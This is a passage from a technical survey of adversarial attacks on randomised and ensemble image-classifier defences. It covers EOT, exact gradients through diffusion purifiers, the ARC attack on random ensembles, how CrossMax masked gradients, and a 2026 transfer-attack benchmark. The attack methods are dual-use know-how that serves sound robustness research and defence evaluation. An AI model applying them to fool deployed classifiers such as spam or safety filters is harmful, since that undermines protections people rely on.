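In 2022, Gao, Shumailov and colleagues, in *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses*, asked whether EOT had been necessary in the first place. They repeated earlier attacks on five defences with the published code, but reduced the number of copies per step to one and adjusted the number of steps and their size. EOT had broken all five with a 100% success rate. For three of them, the comparison was:

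| Defence | Gradients with EOT | Gradients without EOT | Success without EOT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random resizing and padding | 30,000 | 200 | 100% |
| Stochastic activation pruning | 5,000 | 500 | 100% |
| The group that includes image quilting | 30,000 | 1,000 | 99.0% |

Attacks without EOT succeeded 98.4% and 96.1% of the time on the other two. A 200-step attack against random resizing and padding can cover at most 200 of the 12,528 patterns, or 1.6%, and this was enough to fool the defence every time.

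Gao and colleagues explain that PGD draws a new transformation at every step, so a long run with small steps already averages over them. When each step uses only the sign of the gradient from one transformed copy of the image, the steps can cancel out, as they did when the transformation swapped two pixels. Averaging over steps works when most copies give the same gradient sign for each pixel, as they probably do for a slight resize or shift. It even worked for random rotations of up to 90 degrees either way. With 50 gradients per image, the attack succeeded every time, whether it took ten steps with five copies each or 50 steps with one copy each.

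EOT became useful when the randomness increased. Randomised smoothing, originally a way to prove that no small perturbation can change the label, adds Gaussian noise to every pixel value. With a standard deviation of 0.25, plain PGD did well if it ran long enough. With 0.5, which is half the full brightness range and about 16 times the attacker's budget, EOT with 100 steps of ten copies produced the target label 40.3% of the time, compared with 34.8% for plain PGD with 1,000 steps of one copy. Both attacks used 1,000 gradients.

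A sensible test therefore starts with a long run of plain PGD, then averages gradients over randomly altered copies of the image (EOT). If plain PGD succeeds, the defence is not very random. Reporting only the EOT result would hide this and wrongly suggest that a simpler attack would have failed.

### Robustness that comes from mistakes

Gao and colleagues argue that making the defence more random creates another problem. A network that has never seen heavily transformed images classifies them badly, so the defender fine-tunes it on them. Fine-tuning makes the network more invariant, or more likely to give an image the same label whether or not it has been transformed. If the network were perfectly invariant, F(T(x)) would equal F(x) for every transformation T and every image x, including adversarial ones, and the defence would have no effect.

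They work this out in a case with one pixel and two classes. The value x follows a normal distribution with variance 1, centred on +1 for one class and −1 for the other, and the classifier goes by the sign of x. The defence adds a random number with mean 1 and standard deviation σ. Retraining moves the classifier's threshold from 0 to 1 to compensate. Finally, the defender can take a majority vote over many random draws. With σ = 1 and an attacker who can move x by 0.5, their formulas give:

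| Classifier | Clean accuracy | Of those, still correct under attack | Correct under attack, of all inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 84.1% | 82.2% | 69.1% |
| Random shift, no retraining | 71.1% | 85.7% | 60.9% |
| Random shift, retrained | 76.0% | 83.9% | 63.8% |
| Retrained, with a vote over many draws | 84.1% | 82.2% | 69.1% |

Gao and colleagues measure robustness by the third column, where the defence helps until retraining and voting remove the benefit. The last column, the product of the two before it, gives the share of all inputs that the classifier gets right under attack, and the random shift lowers that share. The shift appears to help in the third column only because it makes the classifier get many of the inputs that were easiest to attack wrong even before the attack.

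Their experiments on Imagenette show the same trade-off. They used a version of BaRT with up to six transformations and took a majority vote over 500 predictions. Fine-tuning raised clean accuracy above 90% and the attack's success rate to nearly 100%. With randomised smoothing, targeted attacks almost never worked on the original network at noise levels of 0.3 or more, but worked much more often after fine-tuning.

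The theorem behind this covers only the simple setting and doesn't rule out a defence whose randomness affects adversarial images more than clean ones. Gao and colleagues also acknowledge that random transformations can hinder an attacker who knows little about them and can make only a few queries.

### Averaging the predictions

Many defences classify several augmented copies of an image and combine the results. Xie and colleagues' entry in the 2017 competition averaged predictions over 30 patterns and flipped the image at random. It scored 92.4%, compared with 77.3% for the adversarially trained network alone. But the competition allowed only transfer attacks, so nobody could compute gradients through the finished defence.

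If the attacker can differentiate through the defence, the defence's averaging makes the attack somewhat easier. The more altered copies of an image the defence averages over, the less its output varies and the closer it comes to a fixed function. If the defence uses a fixed set of crops and flips, no randomness is left, so the attacker can average over exactly those copies and compute the gradient without sampling error.

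Averaging over augmentations can still be useful. In 2021, Pérez and colleagues reported that averaging over crops and flips made existing networks more robust without retraining and with almost no loss of clean accuracy. Because their defence is deterministic, a standard attack can test it properly. The gain is then more like the gain from an ordinary ensemble than from hiding a random number from the attacker.

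In the same year, Cohen and Giryes replaced the average with a random forest, a vote among many decision trees, which they trained on the network's logits for randomly augmented copies. Decision trees compare numbers with thresholds, so their derivative is zero almost everywhere. The paper's adaptive attacks included a version of PGD that avoids this problem by attacking the network instead of the forest, averaging its gradient over the augmentations. But an image that lowers the network's average score for the correct class may not change the forest's vote, so surviving this attack is weaker evidence of robustness than surviving one that targets the vote.

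### Diffusion purification

DiffPure, the defence in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, is random in a more complicated way. A diffusion model is a network trained to turn noise into images by removing a little noise at a time. DiffPure first mixes the incoming image with Gaussian noise,

x′ = √a · x + √(1 − a) · noise,

where a smaller a means more noise. The diffusion model then removes the noise in many small steps, most of which add a little fresh noise of their own, and an ordinary classifier labels the result. The paper proves that adding noise brings the distributions of clean and adversarial images closer together, so with enough of it the perturbation should wash out.

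An attacker needs the gradient through the whole chain of steps. Ordinary backpropagation stores each step's intermediate results, so its memory use grows with the number of steps. DiffPure used the adjoint method, which carries the gradient back by solving a second equation and needs only constant memory. With these gradients, AutoAttack left 70.64% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, which was higher than the accuracy of the adversarially trained networks of the time.

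Later estimates are much lower. *ADBM* (2024) put the same defence at 45.83%, and *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) compares this figure with the original one. The main reason for the gap seems to be that numerical errors in the adjoint method's approximation of the gradient weakened the original attack.

Du, Hill and Cai (2026), in *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations*, compute the exact gradient by checkpointing:

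1. Run the purification forwards, and store only the image and the random noise at each step.
2. Starting from the last step, rerun one step from its stored image with the same noise, and backpropagate through that step alone.
3. Pass the gradient to the step before, and repeat until it reaches the input.

This roughly doubles the running time but keeps memory use constant. They compared exact gradients with BPDA's identity on 510 CIFAR-10 images. The attack was PGD with 100 steps and 20 copies per step, and each final label came from 50 purifications:

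| Purifier | Clean accuracy | Under attack, identity | Under attack, exact gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | 93.33% | 86.08% | 41.76% |
| A diffusion model with discrete steps | 90.79% | 76.47% | 35.48% |
| An energy-based model | 84.51% | 49.80% | 6.08% |

The energy-based model also purifies images in many small random steps, here 1,500. EOT used 20 copies per attack step in all three rows and both columns, so only the gradient differed between columns. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* explains that the identity is such a poor substitute here because a diffusion purifier makes substantial, structured changes even to clean images, while blurring and JPEG compression leave an image nearly unchanged.

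The choice between PGD and Auto-PGD made little difference. Auto-PGD with exact gradients reduced DiffPure's accuracy to 42.75%, close to the 44.04% that Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network achieves under AutoAttack, though DiffPure is more accurate on clean images. On 100 ImageNet images with a perturbation limit of 4/255, an attack with exact gradients reduced the accuracy of a ResNet-50 defended by DiffPure to 22%, compared with the 40.93% reported in the DiffPure paper.

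### How many purifications?

The number of samples matters both when computing the attack and when judging it. Attacks now commonly use 20 copies per step. *AMRM-Pure* (2026), which proposes a new purifier, uses 200 steps of 20 copies with exact gradients, which takes 4,000 passes through the entire purification for each image. *DiffBreak* (Kassis, Hengartner and Yu, 2024) uses up to 128 copies per step. It also reports errors in earlier checkpointing code, such as slightly different time steps in the forward and backward passes, that had made purification look more robust than it was.

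Purifying each attacked image only once gives an unreliable measure of accuracy. Du and colleagues ran their attack on DiffPure three times with the same 60 images, and measured accuracies of 48.3%, 56.7% and 58.3% with one purification per image. With 50 purifications per image, the three results were between 55.0% and 58.3%.

Using more purifications also changes accuracy, because the more likely outcome wins the majority vote more often. If an image has a 60% chance of a correct label after one purification, a majority vote over 50 is correct about 90% of the time. If the chance is 40%, the vote is nearly always wrong. Averaging therefore helps the defender against a weak attack and hurts against a strong one. Du and colleagues found that going from one purification to 50 raised DiffPure's accuracy from 80.39% to 86.08% under the identity attack, but lowered it from 43.53% to 41.76% under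 exact gradients.

An attacker may only need to succeed once. Someone who sends the same picture to a spam filter ten times succeeds if any one purification fails, which happens 65% of the time if each is correct 90% of the time. When Kassis and colleagues counted an attack as successful if any of several purifications failed, robust accuracy dropped below 17.19%. A majority vote restored some of that accuracy, but they then defeated the vote with smooth perturbations that change many neighbouring pixels together.

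Researchers disagree about whether averaging itself weakens the attack. Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *DiffHammer*, argue that the gradients from different purifications can conflict, so averaging them all gives a poor direction. Their attack therefore targets only the vulnerable purifications. Kassis and colleagues reply that DiffHammer's gradients contained errors, and that with correct gradients the standard averaged attack does better than such refinements. The results of Du and colleagues fit that reply when the defence averages over many purifications, since the attack then maximises nearly the same quantity that decides the label. When a single misclassified purification counts as a success for the attacker, the average loss is no longer the obvious objective, and the case for concentrating on the most vulnerable purifications is stronger.

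## How are ensemble defences attacked when averaging gradients misleads?

An ensemble defence can combine several networks or several parts of one network. Attackers usually step along the average of the members' gradients, as they do for random transformations. This works when the members share weaknesses. Otherwise, the average can point in a direction that fools none of them, and some ways of combining the members' outputs hide the useful gradients altogether.

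### Two linear classifiers

The simplest randomised ensemble holds a few networks and picks one at random for each image. The attacker knows all the networks and their probabilities, but not which one the defence will pick. The attacker tries to lower the expected accuracy, which is the total probability of the networks that still give the correct label. With so few networks, the attacker can compute the average loss exactly, without sampling noise.

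Suppose an image has two pixel values and the ensemble has two linear classifiers, picked with equal probability. Their weights are (1, 0) and (−0.8, 0.6). Each classifies the image correctly when its score is positive, and both scores start at 0.9. The attacker can change the image by an L2 distance of at most 1.

The average of the two weight vectors is (−0.8 + 1, 0 + 0.6)/2 = (0.1, 0.3). To lower the scores, the averaged attack moves in the opposite direction until it reaches the edge of the budget:

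| Attack | Perturbation | First score | Second score | Expected error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged gradient | (−0.32, −0.95) | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0 |
| First classifier alone | (−1, 0) | −0.1 | 1.7 | ½ |
| Second classifier alone | (0.8, −0.6) | 1.7 | −0.1 | ½ |

No permitted perturbation fools both classifiers, so the highest expected error an attack can achieve is one half, but the attack that averages their gradients fools neither. The two gradients have opposite signs for the first pixel value and mostly cancel, so the attack uses nearly all its perturbation budget on the second value, which has no effect on the first classifier.

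This failure depends on starting from the unaltered image. With cross-entropy loss, a random start would tip the attack towards one classifier and eventually fool it. But random starts don't help if the second classifier's weights are (0, 1) instead. The averaged attack then leaves both scores at 0.19, which gives the highest average loss, 0.60, but fools neither classifier. Attacking the first classifier alone fools it, but gives an average loss of only 0.54.

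### ARC

In *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles*, Dbouk and Shanbhag (2022) prove that, for linear classifiers with two labels, each step of the averaged attack is the same as a PGD step against an auxiliary classifier. The auxiliary classifier's weights are a weighted sum of the members' weights, where each member's share is its selection probability times the probability it gives to the wrong label. This classifier need not belong to the ensemble, so fooling it may not fool any member. If the weighted sum is zero, the attack doesn't move the input.

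They call an attack consistent if it always finds a perturbation that fools at least one member when such a perturbation exists and all members classify the clean image correctly. The averaged attack is not consistent. Their alternative, ARC (attacking randomised ensembles of classifiers), is consistent for linear classifiers. It works as follows:

1. Take the members in order of selection probability, the most likely first.
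2. Find the direction that fools the current member with the smallest change.
3. Add enough of that direction to the existing perturbation to fool this member, if the budget allows it, and rescale the result to the full budget.
4. Keep the new perturbation only if the ensemble's expected accuracy does not rise.

In the first example, ARC starts with (−1, 0), which fools the first classifier. Its second candidate, about (0.78, −0.63), fools the second classifier but no longer the first, so the expected error stays at one half.

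For deep networks, ARC replaces each member with a linear approximation at the current image, takes a short step towards the nearest approximate decision boundary, and repeats. Checking every wrong class is slow when there are many, but Dbouk and Shanbhag found that checking only four made the attack more than 14 times faster on CIFAR-100 without making it less accurate.

ARC's consistency doesn't guarantee that it finds the best perturbation. *Robust Attacks against Multiple Classifiers* (2019) reported that attacking the average can be arbitrarily ineffective. It also proved that finding the optimal attack is NP-hard in general when the number of classifiers grows with the input size, even for linear classifiers with two labels.

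### The defence that ARC broke

ARC's main target was boosted adversarial training (BAT), a defence from *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks* (2020). BAT trains one network adversarially and a second on images that fool the first, then picks between them at random. The paper noted that averaging the logits made a stronger attack than averaging the losses, but both methods attack an average.

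Dbouk and Shanbhag compared the averaged attack with ARC on two-network ensembles. These are the robust accuracies under L∞ budgets of 8/255, or 4/255 for ImageNet:

| Dataset | First network alone, PGD | Ensemble, averaged attack | Ensemble, ARC |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 53.55% | 65.99% | 52.01% |
| CIFAR-10 | 45.66% | 61.10% | 40.71% |
| CIFAR-100 | 22.29% | 33.37% | 17.45% |
| ImageNet | 24.33% | 35.92% | 19.54% |

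Under ARC, the ensemble is less robust than its first network alone on all four datasets, whereas under the averaged attack the second network appears to add 11 to 16 percentage points of robustness.

A much simpler attack, ordinary PGD against the first network alone, would have exposed the problem. The defence picked that network about 90% of the time, and on CIFAR-10 this attack leaves it 45.66% accurate. Even if the second network classified every attacked image correctly, the ensemble's accuracy would be at most about 51%, which is at least 10 points lower than when the attack averages gradients over both networks.

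More computation didn't help the averaged attack. The ensemble's measured accuracy rose from 61.10% to 62.80% with a random start, and to 62.95% with ten restarts. When restarted, the attack keeps the perturbation with the highest average loss, which may not be the one that fools the most networks, as in the example with perpendicular weights.

The gap was even larger for three networks trained with DVERGE, a method that gives ensemble members different weaknesses. Each network correctly classified about 87% of the images made against another member, but none of those made against itself. With one of the three picked at random, accuracy was 43.36% under the averaged attack and 14.88% under ARC. Attacking only one network per image would leave accuracy at about 58%, so ARC must often have found images that fooled two or three networks at once, even though images made against one network rarely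 fooled the others.

### When does picking at random help?

Dbouk and Shanbhag (2023), in *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations*, work out when random selection can help. Let r1 and r2 be the error rates of two networks under the best possible attack on each. Let p be the share of images for which the attacker can fool either network but cannot fool both with the same perturbation. Random selection beats the better network exactly when

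p > |r1 − r2|.

The defender's best choice is then to pick each network half the time, which gives an error of (r1 + r2 − p)/2. If the two error rates are 50% and 60%, and p is 30%, the ensemble's error is 40%. With the same error rates but p below 10%, the defender should use only the first network.

The theorem explains what was wrong with BAT. Its second network had nearly 100% error under attack, so p would have to exceed the first network's robust accuracy. That is impossible if the first network's error is 50% or less, because p cannot be larger than either error rate. The theorem also rules out a 90–10 split as the only optimum, so the averaged attack favouring one was itself a sign of a poor evaluation.

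If the error rates of more than two networks are r1, r2, r3 and so on, from lowest to highest, the ensemble's error cannot be lower than the smallest of r1, r2/2, r3/3 and so on. An ensemble of four networks, each with an error of 50%, could therefore reach 12.5% at best, and only if their weaknesses never overlapped.

In practice the gains are much smaller. Dbouk and Shanbhag's training method, BARRE, attacks the whole ensemble, including the network being trained, so that later members stay robust. Under a modified ARC attack, four ResNet-18 networks trained this way reached 52.13% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 48.72% for one adversarially trained network. Four networks trained separately, with no attempt to make them different, reached 51.43%. A conventional ensemble that combined four networks' outputs reached 52.15% but took four times as much computation per image. Random selection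 seems to make the classifier modestly more robust at the running time of one network, if every member is fairly robust.

### When one network dominates

Averaging can also fail when one network's gradient is much larger than the others'. Suppose three networks have gradients of 9, −1 and −2 for the same pixel value. Their average is 2, so a sign step raises the value, although lowering it would increase the loss for two of the three networks.

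Ravikumar, Kodge and colleagues (2020), in *TREND*, call this gradient domination. For one CIFAR-10 image, they found that the signs of the averaged gradient were almost identical to those of a single member. Their remedy is to take the sign of each network's gradient before averaging:

step = α · sign(sign(g1) + sign(g2) + … + sign(gM)).

This takes no extra computation and raised the attack success rate by a factor of up to 1.56. The advantage was clearest at small budgets, and at about 8/255 the ordinary average did nearly as well. A stricter version, which changes a pixel value only if all the networks' gradients point in the same direction, became less effective as the ensemble grew.

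Giving each classifier an equal vote makes sense when the defence counts votes. It doesn't solve the problem in the two-classifier example, where the gradients have the same length but conflict.

An attack can also adjust how much weight each network gets as it runs. Mahmood, Rathbun and colleagues (2025) do this in *Game Theoretic Mixed Experts for Combinational Adversarial Machine Learning*, with an attack called MAGE. For any member that transforms its input, MAGE also averages over randomly transformed copies of the image. The members may share very few weaknesses. In the paper's tests, images made against a random-transformation defence fooled two adversarially trained networks less than 1% of the time.

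Fooling each member separately may not fool the ensemble, since their wrong votes can go to different labels. If MAGE fails, a second stage picks a wrong label that one member already gives and pushes the others towards it. Against an ensemble of an ordinary vision transformer and an ordinary ResNet, MAGE with this second stage raised the success rate by 14.4% over attacks on one network at a time, compared with 1.4% without it.

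### Ensemble everything everywhere

Some defences build an ensemble from a single network. *Ensemble everything everywhere* (Fort and Lakshminarayanan, 2024) combines noisy copies of the image at several resolutions with predictions from many of the network's layers.

The defence makes copies of a CIFAR image that are 32, 16, 8 and 4 pixels wide. It adds random noise to each copy, enlarges it to 32 pixels and adds noise again. It also shifts the copies by up to 3 pixels and slightly changes their contrast and colour. The network receives all four copies as a single image with 12 channels instead of three. The idea came from the small, constant movements of the human eye.

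The second part attaches a linear classifier to each of many intermediate layers. Fort and Lakshminarayanan had noticed that when an attack made a network label a dog as a car, the features in its intermediate layers still mostly indicated a dog. An attacker would have to change the predictions from all these layers as well as the final one.

The third part is CrossMax, which combines the layers' logits. With an ordinary mean, one layer with an extreme logit can decide the result. CrossMax limits this in three steps:

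1. Subtract each layer's highest logit from all its logits.
2. For each class, subtract the highest remaining value across the layers.
3. For each class, output the median across the layers, or the k-th highest value. The released code uses the third highest.

The inspiration was the Vickrey auction, in which the winner pays the second-highest bid, so an extravagant bid doesn't set the price. Suppose an attacker has made layer C extremely confident that a dog is a car:

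| Layer | Logits for dog, car, cat | After step 1 | After step 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3, 1, 0 | 0, −2, −3 | 0, −2, −1 |
| B | 2, 1, 0 | 0, −1, −2 | 0, −1, 0 |
| C | 0, 20, 1 | −20, 0, −19 | −20, 0, −17 |

The mean logits are 1.7, 7.3 and 0.3, so an ordinary ensemble would predict "car". The medians after step 2 are 0, −1 and −1, so CrossMax predicts "dog".

The same example shows why CrossMax is hard to attack with gradients. The median for "dog" stays at 0 as long as layers A and B rank it first, and the median for "car" comes from layer B. The gap between them depends only on B, so an attack on that gap gets no gradient through A or C. As the logits change, the layer that supplies the median can change too. Fort and Lakshminarayanan intended this switching, but it may just make the gradient a poor guide to adversarial images that still exist.

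They reported about 72% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100 under AutoAttack at 8/255, without adversarial training. A little adversarial training raised the figures to 78% and 51%. Attacks on the network also produced images that looked like the target class to people, as attacks on adversarially trained networks often do.

### Replacing CrossMax with a mean

In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) first tested whether the gradients were reliable. They plotted the loss around an image and found many tall, narrow spikes. Fixing the random numbers removed most of the spikes but left a substantial local minimum. Averaging over the randomness smoothed the broad shape of the loss, though small spikes remained.

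They then tested the attack from the original evaluation by retraining the network's final layer so that every test image was certain to have an adversarial image nearby. The attack found one only 60% of the time, so it was too weak to support a claim of robustness.

Their main step was a transfer attack on a simplified copy of the defence. They replaced CrossMax with an ordinary mean of the layers' logits, attacked that version, and gave the resulting images to the real defence. Accuracy fell when they removed CrossMax, which could have meant either that CrossMax made the network robust or that it masked the gradients. The same images also fooled the defence with CrossMax in place, which showed that it had been masking the gradients. The mean gives every layer a gradient, so the attack can push all the layers towards a wrong label, and once enough of them agree, CrossMax outputs that label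 too.

Zhang and colleagues tested 100 images per dataset, using ResNet-152 networks that they trained with the released code. These are the average accuracies over ten runs:

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD, 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| … computed on the mean version, then transferred | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| … with EOT | 27.5% | 19.5% |
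| … with more steps, more copies and a margin loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |

Plain PGD already beat AutoAttack, probably because its many steps averaged out some of the randomness. The transfer then lowered accuracy by 21.4 points on CIFAR-10 and 12.4 on CIFAR-100. Adding EOT seems to matter less than the transfer, but the last row also includes extra EOT, with up to 100 copies per step. In a separate test with Auto-PGD, results kept improving up to about 100 copies.

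That Auto-PGD attack also used the mean version and EOT. It started with a budget of 3ε, reduced it to 2ε after 30% of the steps, and used the permitted ε for the last 40%. The larger early budget gives the attack more room to find a promising direction. With 1,000 steps, it reduced accuracy to 13.8% and 15.9%. Counting the better of the two attacks for each image lowered these figures to 10.9% and 13.6%.

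The 11% figure was measured on 100 images, so its sampling error is about 3 points, which is far too small to explain the gap between it and the original claim. However, the networks tested were weaker than the largest ones in the original paper.

### A bug in the attack

The first version of this evaluation, in November 2024, reported that accuracy fell almost to zero. Fort (2025), in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, explains why that result was wrong. The attack ran for up to 20 rounds, each starting from the image the previous round had produced. The code limited each round's change to 8/255 but measured it from that round's starting image instead of the original.

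The total perturbation could therefore grow to 160/255. When Fort reran the code, the largest change was about 8, 15.8, 23.6 and 30.5 levels after rounds one to four, respectively. One published example had reached 83/255, which is plainly visible. Zhang and colleagues acknowledged the error, and the accuracies in the table come from their corrected version.

Fort also ran a correctly bounded attack on a stronger version of the defence, which used all 54 layers of the ResNet-152, and measured a preliminary robust accuracy above 20% on CIFAR-100. The corrected 13.8% came from a different network and a different attack, so the two results don't conflict, and both are far below 48%.

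Zhang and colleagues now recommend saving the finished images to disk and checking them with a separate program that has the original images and the unmodified defence. Such a program would have caught the error by measuring how far each finished image was from its original.

Fort also objects that some successful perturbations may change what people see. At a lecture, an audience shown two attacked images and a short list of classes mostly agreed with the network's new labels, which were "road" for a house and "mountain" for a sea. If a perturbation changes the subject of the picture, the new label shouldn't count as an error. But two tiny images and a restricted choice of answers are little evidence of how often this happens, and Zhang and colleagues found that only some of their perturbations looked meaningful.

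Recognisable perturbations are also weak evidence of robustness. ME-Net, an earlier defence that deletes random pixels and reconstructs the image, had gradients that looked meaningful to people too. When *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* averaged ME-Net's gradients over 40 random masks, the defence's accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 35% to 15%.

### A front end that hides the gradient

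"Ensemble everything everywhere" adds random noise to its input and sorts its layers' logits, so problems with its gradients are to be expected. Boytsov, Joshi and Condessa (2024), in *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks*, found gradient masking even in a network made only of ordinary differentiable parts. They put a small denoising network in front of a classifier and adversarially trained only the denoiser, for at most one epoch with a tiny learning rate. The denoiser barely changed the image, and clean accuracy stayed the same.

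With this front end, a ResNet-18 trained on clean CIFAR-10 images was 88% accurate under PGD with 50 steps and five restarts. But Square Attack, which uses only the scores, reduced its accuracy to 1%, and skipping the front end when computing gradients reduced it to 0%. AutoAttack includes Square Attack, so it would correctly show that this network isn't robust.

Boytsov and colleagues then combined three such networks into a randomised ensemble that picks one for each query. Accuracy under Square Attack rose to 74%, presumably because the scores vary between queries even when the image doesn't, so they no longer show which changes to the image help the attack. Bypassing the front ends still reduced the ensemble's accuracy to 3%.

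The most extreme result came from classifiers that had first undergone adversarial training at a budget of 2/255. These are the accuracies on 500 CIFAR-10 images at 8/255:

| Defence | Clean | AutoAttack's gradient attacks | With Square Attack added | Transfer from the classifier alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One network with a front end | 95.2% | 92.4% | 41.0% | 15.2% |
| Random choice of three | 94.4% | 92.4% | 90.8% | 18.2% |

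For the ensemble, the researchers used the EOT version of AutoAttack's gradient attacks and added Square Attack, which that version normally leaves out. For the simpler adaptive attack in the last column, they ran Auto-PGD on the classifier without the front end, since the front end hardly changes the image, and then tested the resulting adversarial images on the full defence.

Randomness alone did not defeat AutoAttack. Boytsov and colleagues also built randomised ensembles from three different architectures without front ends. Their accuracy under AutoAttack was 29% to 47%, slightly below the average robust accuracy of their members under PGD. When the members had front ends, masked gradients stopped AutoAttack's gradient-based attacks, and the random choice of member stopped its one gradient-free attack.

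Another test also suggests masking. Networks with front ends kept some accuracy even at a budget of 1, the full brightness range. An attacker with that budget can replace the whole image, so a working attack should always succeed.

### Rules for adaptive testing

*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* examined thirteen published defences and substantially reduced the robustness of all of them. Nearly all their designers had already tried adaptive attacks, and breaking the defences required no new techniques. The paper draws out several rules:

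1. Start with plain gradient steps on a suitable loss, and add complications only when they fail.
2. Attack the whole defence where possible, including any preprocessing.
3. If the defence has many parts, find the ones that matter and target them.
4. Choose a loss that is easy to optimise, which may mean aiming for a particular wrong label.
5. Make sure that a higher loss means a stronger attack.
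6. Try different optimisers and settings, including attacks without gradients.
7. If the defence uses adversarial training, train it against a strong adaptive attack.

The second and third rules are compatible, even though the attack on "Ensemble everything everywhere" relied on leaving CrossMax out. Zhang and colleagues used the simplified version only to compute gradients, and judged every image on the full defence.

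In one ensemble based on error-correcting codes, each network answered a different yes-or-no question about the image, and the defence chose the class whose pattern of answers fitted best. The implementation applied a sigmoid, a logarithm, a softmax and another logarithm in sequence, which made the gradients numerically unstable. An attack that removed the sigmoid and the first logarithm and used a margin loss reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 from a reported 57% to below 20%. Targeting all nine wrong labels from five random starts reduced it to below 5%.

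Better attack settings were enough to break another ensemble, which was trained to make its members' predictions diverse. Its reported accuracy was 48% at a budget of 0.01. Tripling the step size reduced this to 26%, and running 250 steps instead of 10 reduced it to 10%. Repeating the attack three times reduced it to 7%. A different attack, which starts from a badly distorted, misclassified image and works back towards the original, reduced it to zero.

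The averaged attack breaks the fifth rule on randomised ensembles. Another defence failed for a similar reason. It rejected an image unless a separate detector for the predicted class accepted it. After fooling the classifier, the designers' attack raised the highest score among the wrong classes' detectors, although only the predicted class's detector mattered. An attack that targeted the same wrong class in both the classifier and the detector reduced robust accuracy from 30% to 11%.

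ME-Net illustrates the last rule. Its adversarially trained version's accuracy under attack fell from 50% to 32% when the attack averaged over the random masks. Adversarial training alone gave the same type of network more than 40%. The attack used in training had not averaged over the masks, so it probably missed the strongest adversarial images.

These rules have exceptions. EMPIR takes a majority vote among three networks that store numbers at different precisions. Averaging their probabilities breaks the fifth rule, because two networks can decide the vote regardless of the third's probability. But 100 steps of PGD on that average still reduced CIFAR-10 accuracy to 1.5% at a budget of 0.031. Attacking the average is therefore a reasonable first step against an ensemble, as long as the tester also attacks each member alone and checks whether that lowers the ensemble's accuracy further.

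## How strong are augmentation-aware attacks beside other leading attacks?

Besides using augmentation, an attacker can make an attack transfer by looking for broader peaks in the loss, retraining the surrogate, or attacking several networks at once. In February 2026, Wang and colleagues compared more than a hundred transfer attacks of all these kinds. OPS, which averages gradients over chains of random augmentations, had the highest average success rate. But it computes far more gradients than most of the others, and on defended networks an attack that retrains the surrogate does just as well.

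### The 2026 benchmark

Each untargeted attack alters 1,000 ImageNet-type photographs, resized to 224 by 224 pixels, with ε = 16/255 and 10 steps of 1.6/255. The usual surrogate is ResNet-50. The altered images then go to four convolutional networks, four vision transformers and five defences: an adversarially trained network, a randomised-smoothing network, the HGD denoiser, and the purifiers NRP and DiffPure.

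These are average success rates, in per cent. The last two columns average the benchmark's results for individual networks:

| Attack | Main idea | All 13 networks | Four transformers | Five defences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM | none (baseline) | 27.7 | 12.3 | 24.6 |
| MI-FGSM | momentum | 38.3 | 22.8 | 31.5 |
| DI | augmentation | 49.6 | 40.5 | 38.1 |
| MBA | several networks | 74.1 | 71.0 | 56.6 |
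| L2T | augmentation | 76.4 | 79.6 | 59.2 |
| MEF | refined gradient | 77.5 | 81.6 | 60.3 |
| DRA | retrained surrogate | 86.4 | 82.0 | 82.3 |
| OPS | augmentation | 91.2 | 94.8 | 82.0 |

MEF, the best attack that only refines the gradient, samples points near the current image and raises the loss where it is lowest, which favours broad peaks. DRA fine-tunes the surrogate before the attack so that its gradients point away from typical images of the correct class. MBA also fine-tunes the surrogate, then draws many slightly different sets of weights and maximises their average loss. Two other families come close to these: LTP, which trains a generator network to produce the perturbation, averages 75.1%, and BFA, which disrupts features in the surrogate's intermediate layers, averages about 71%.

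Without OPS, augmentation attacks would not lead, because L2T is one point behind MEF and ten behind DRA. Augmentation attacks also vary widely in strength. TI, which blurs the gradient, averages 38.8%, almost the same as momentum alone.

The overall averages include the surrogate, ResNet-50, which iterative attacks fool nearly every time. Leaving it out lowers I-FGSM's average to 21.7% and OPS's only to 90.4%, so the gap is a little wider than the table suggests. MBA's average is inflated more, because it includes all four surrogates that the benchmark lists for ensemble attacks. On the other nine networks, MBA averages 63.0%, while L2T averages 68.2% with one surrogate. Some ensemble attacks may not have used all four surrogates. Ghost Networks, for example, fooled Inception-v3 only 51.6% of the time, which is surprisingly low for a surrogate.

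### Categories that overlap

Attacks from different categories in the benchmark can perform almost identically. Momentum integrated gradients (MIG) is classed as a gradient-refining attack and SI as an augmentation attack, but both have an average success rate of 47.9%, and their rates differ by at most 1.2 percentage points on any of the thirteen networks.

This is because SI and MIG do almost the same thing. SI averages gradients over darkened copies of the image. MIG averages them over copies that brighten evenly from black to the original, then multiplies the result by the original pixel values. Pixel values are never negative, so the multiplication doesn't flip the sign of any pixel's gradient within a step. It only changes how much each pixel's gradient counts in the momentum.

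Several other gradient-refining attacks average gradients at randomly sampled points around the image, which amounts to augmentation with noise. Most of the augmentation attacks also use momentum. Wang and colleagues warn that comparisons across categories can mislead, because an attacker can combine methods from several categories.

### How much do the attacks achieve against defences?

On the adversarially trained network, FGSM, I-FGSM and MI-FGSM all score about 40%. Most of that probably comes from images the network would misclassify without an attack, but the benchmark doesn't report its error on clean images. DI scores 41.4%, MEF 47.6% and L2T 48.6%, and most other attacks also score between 40% and 50%.

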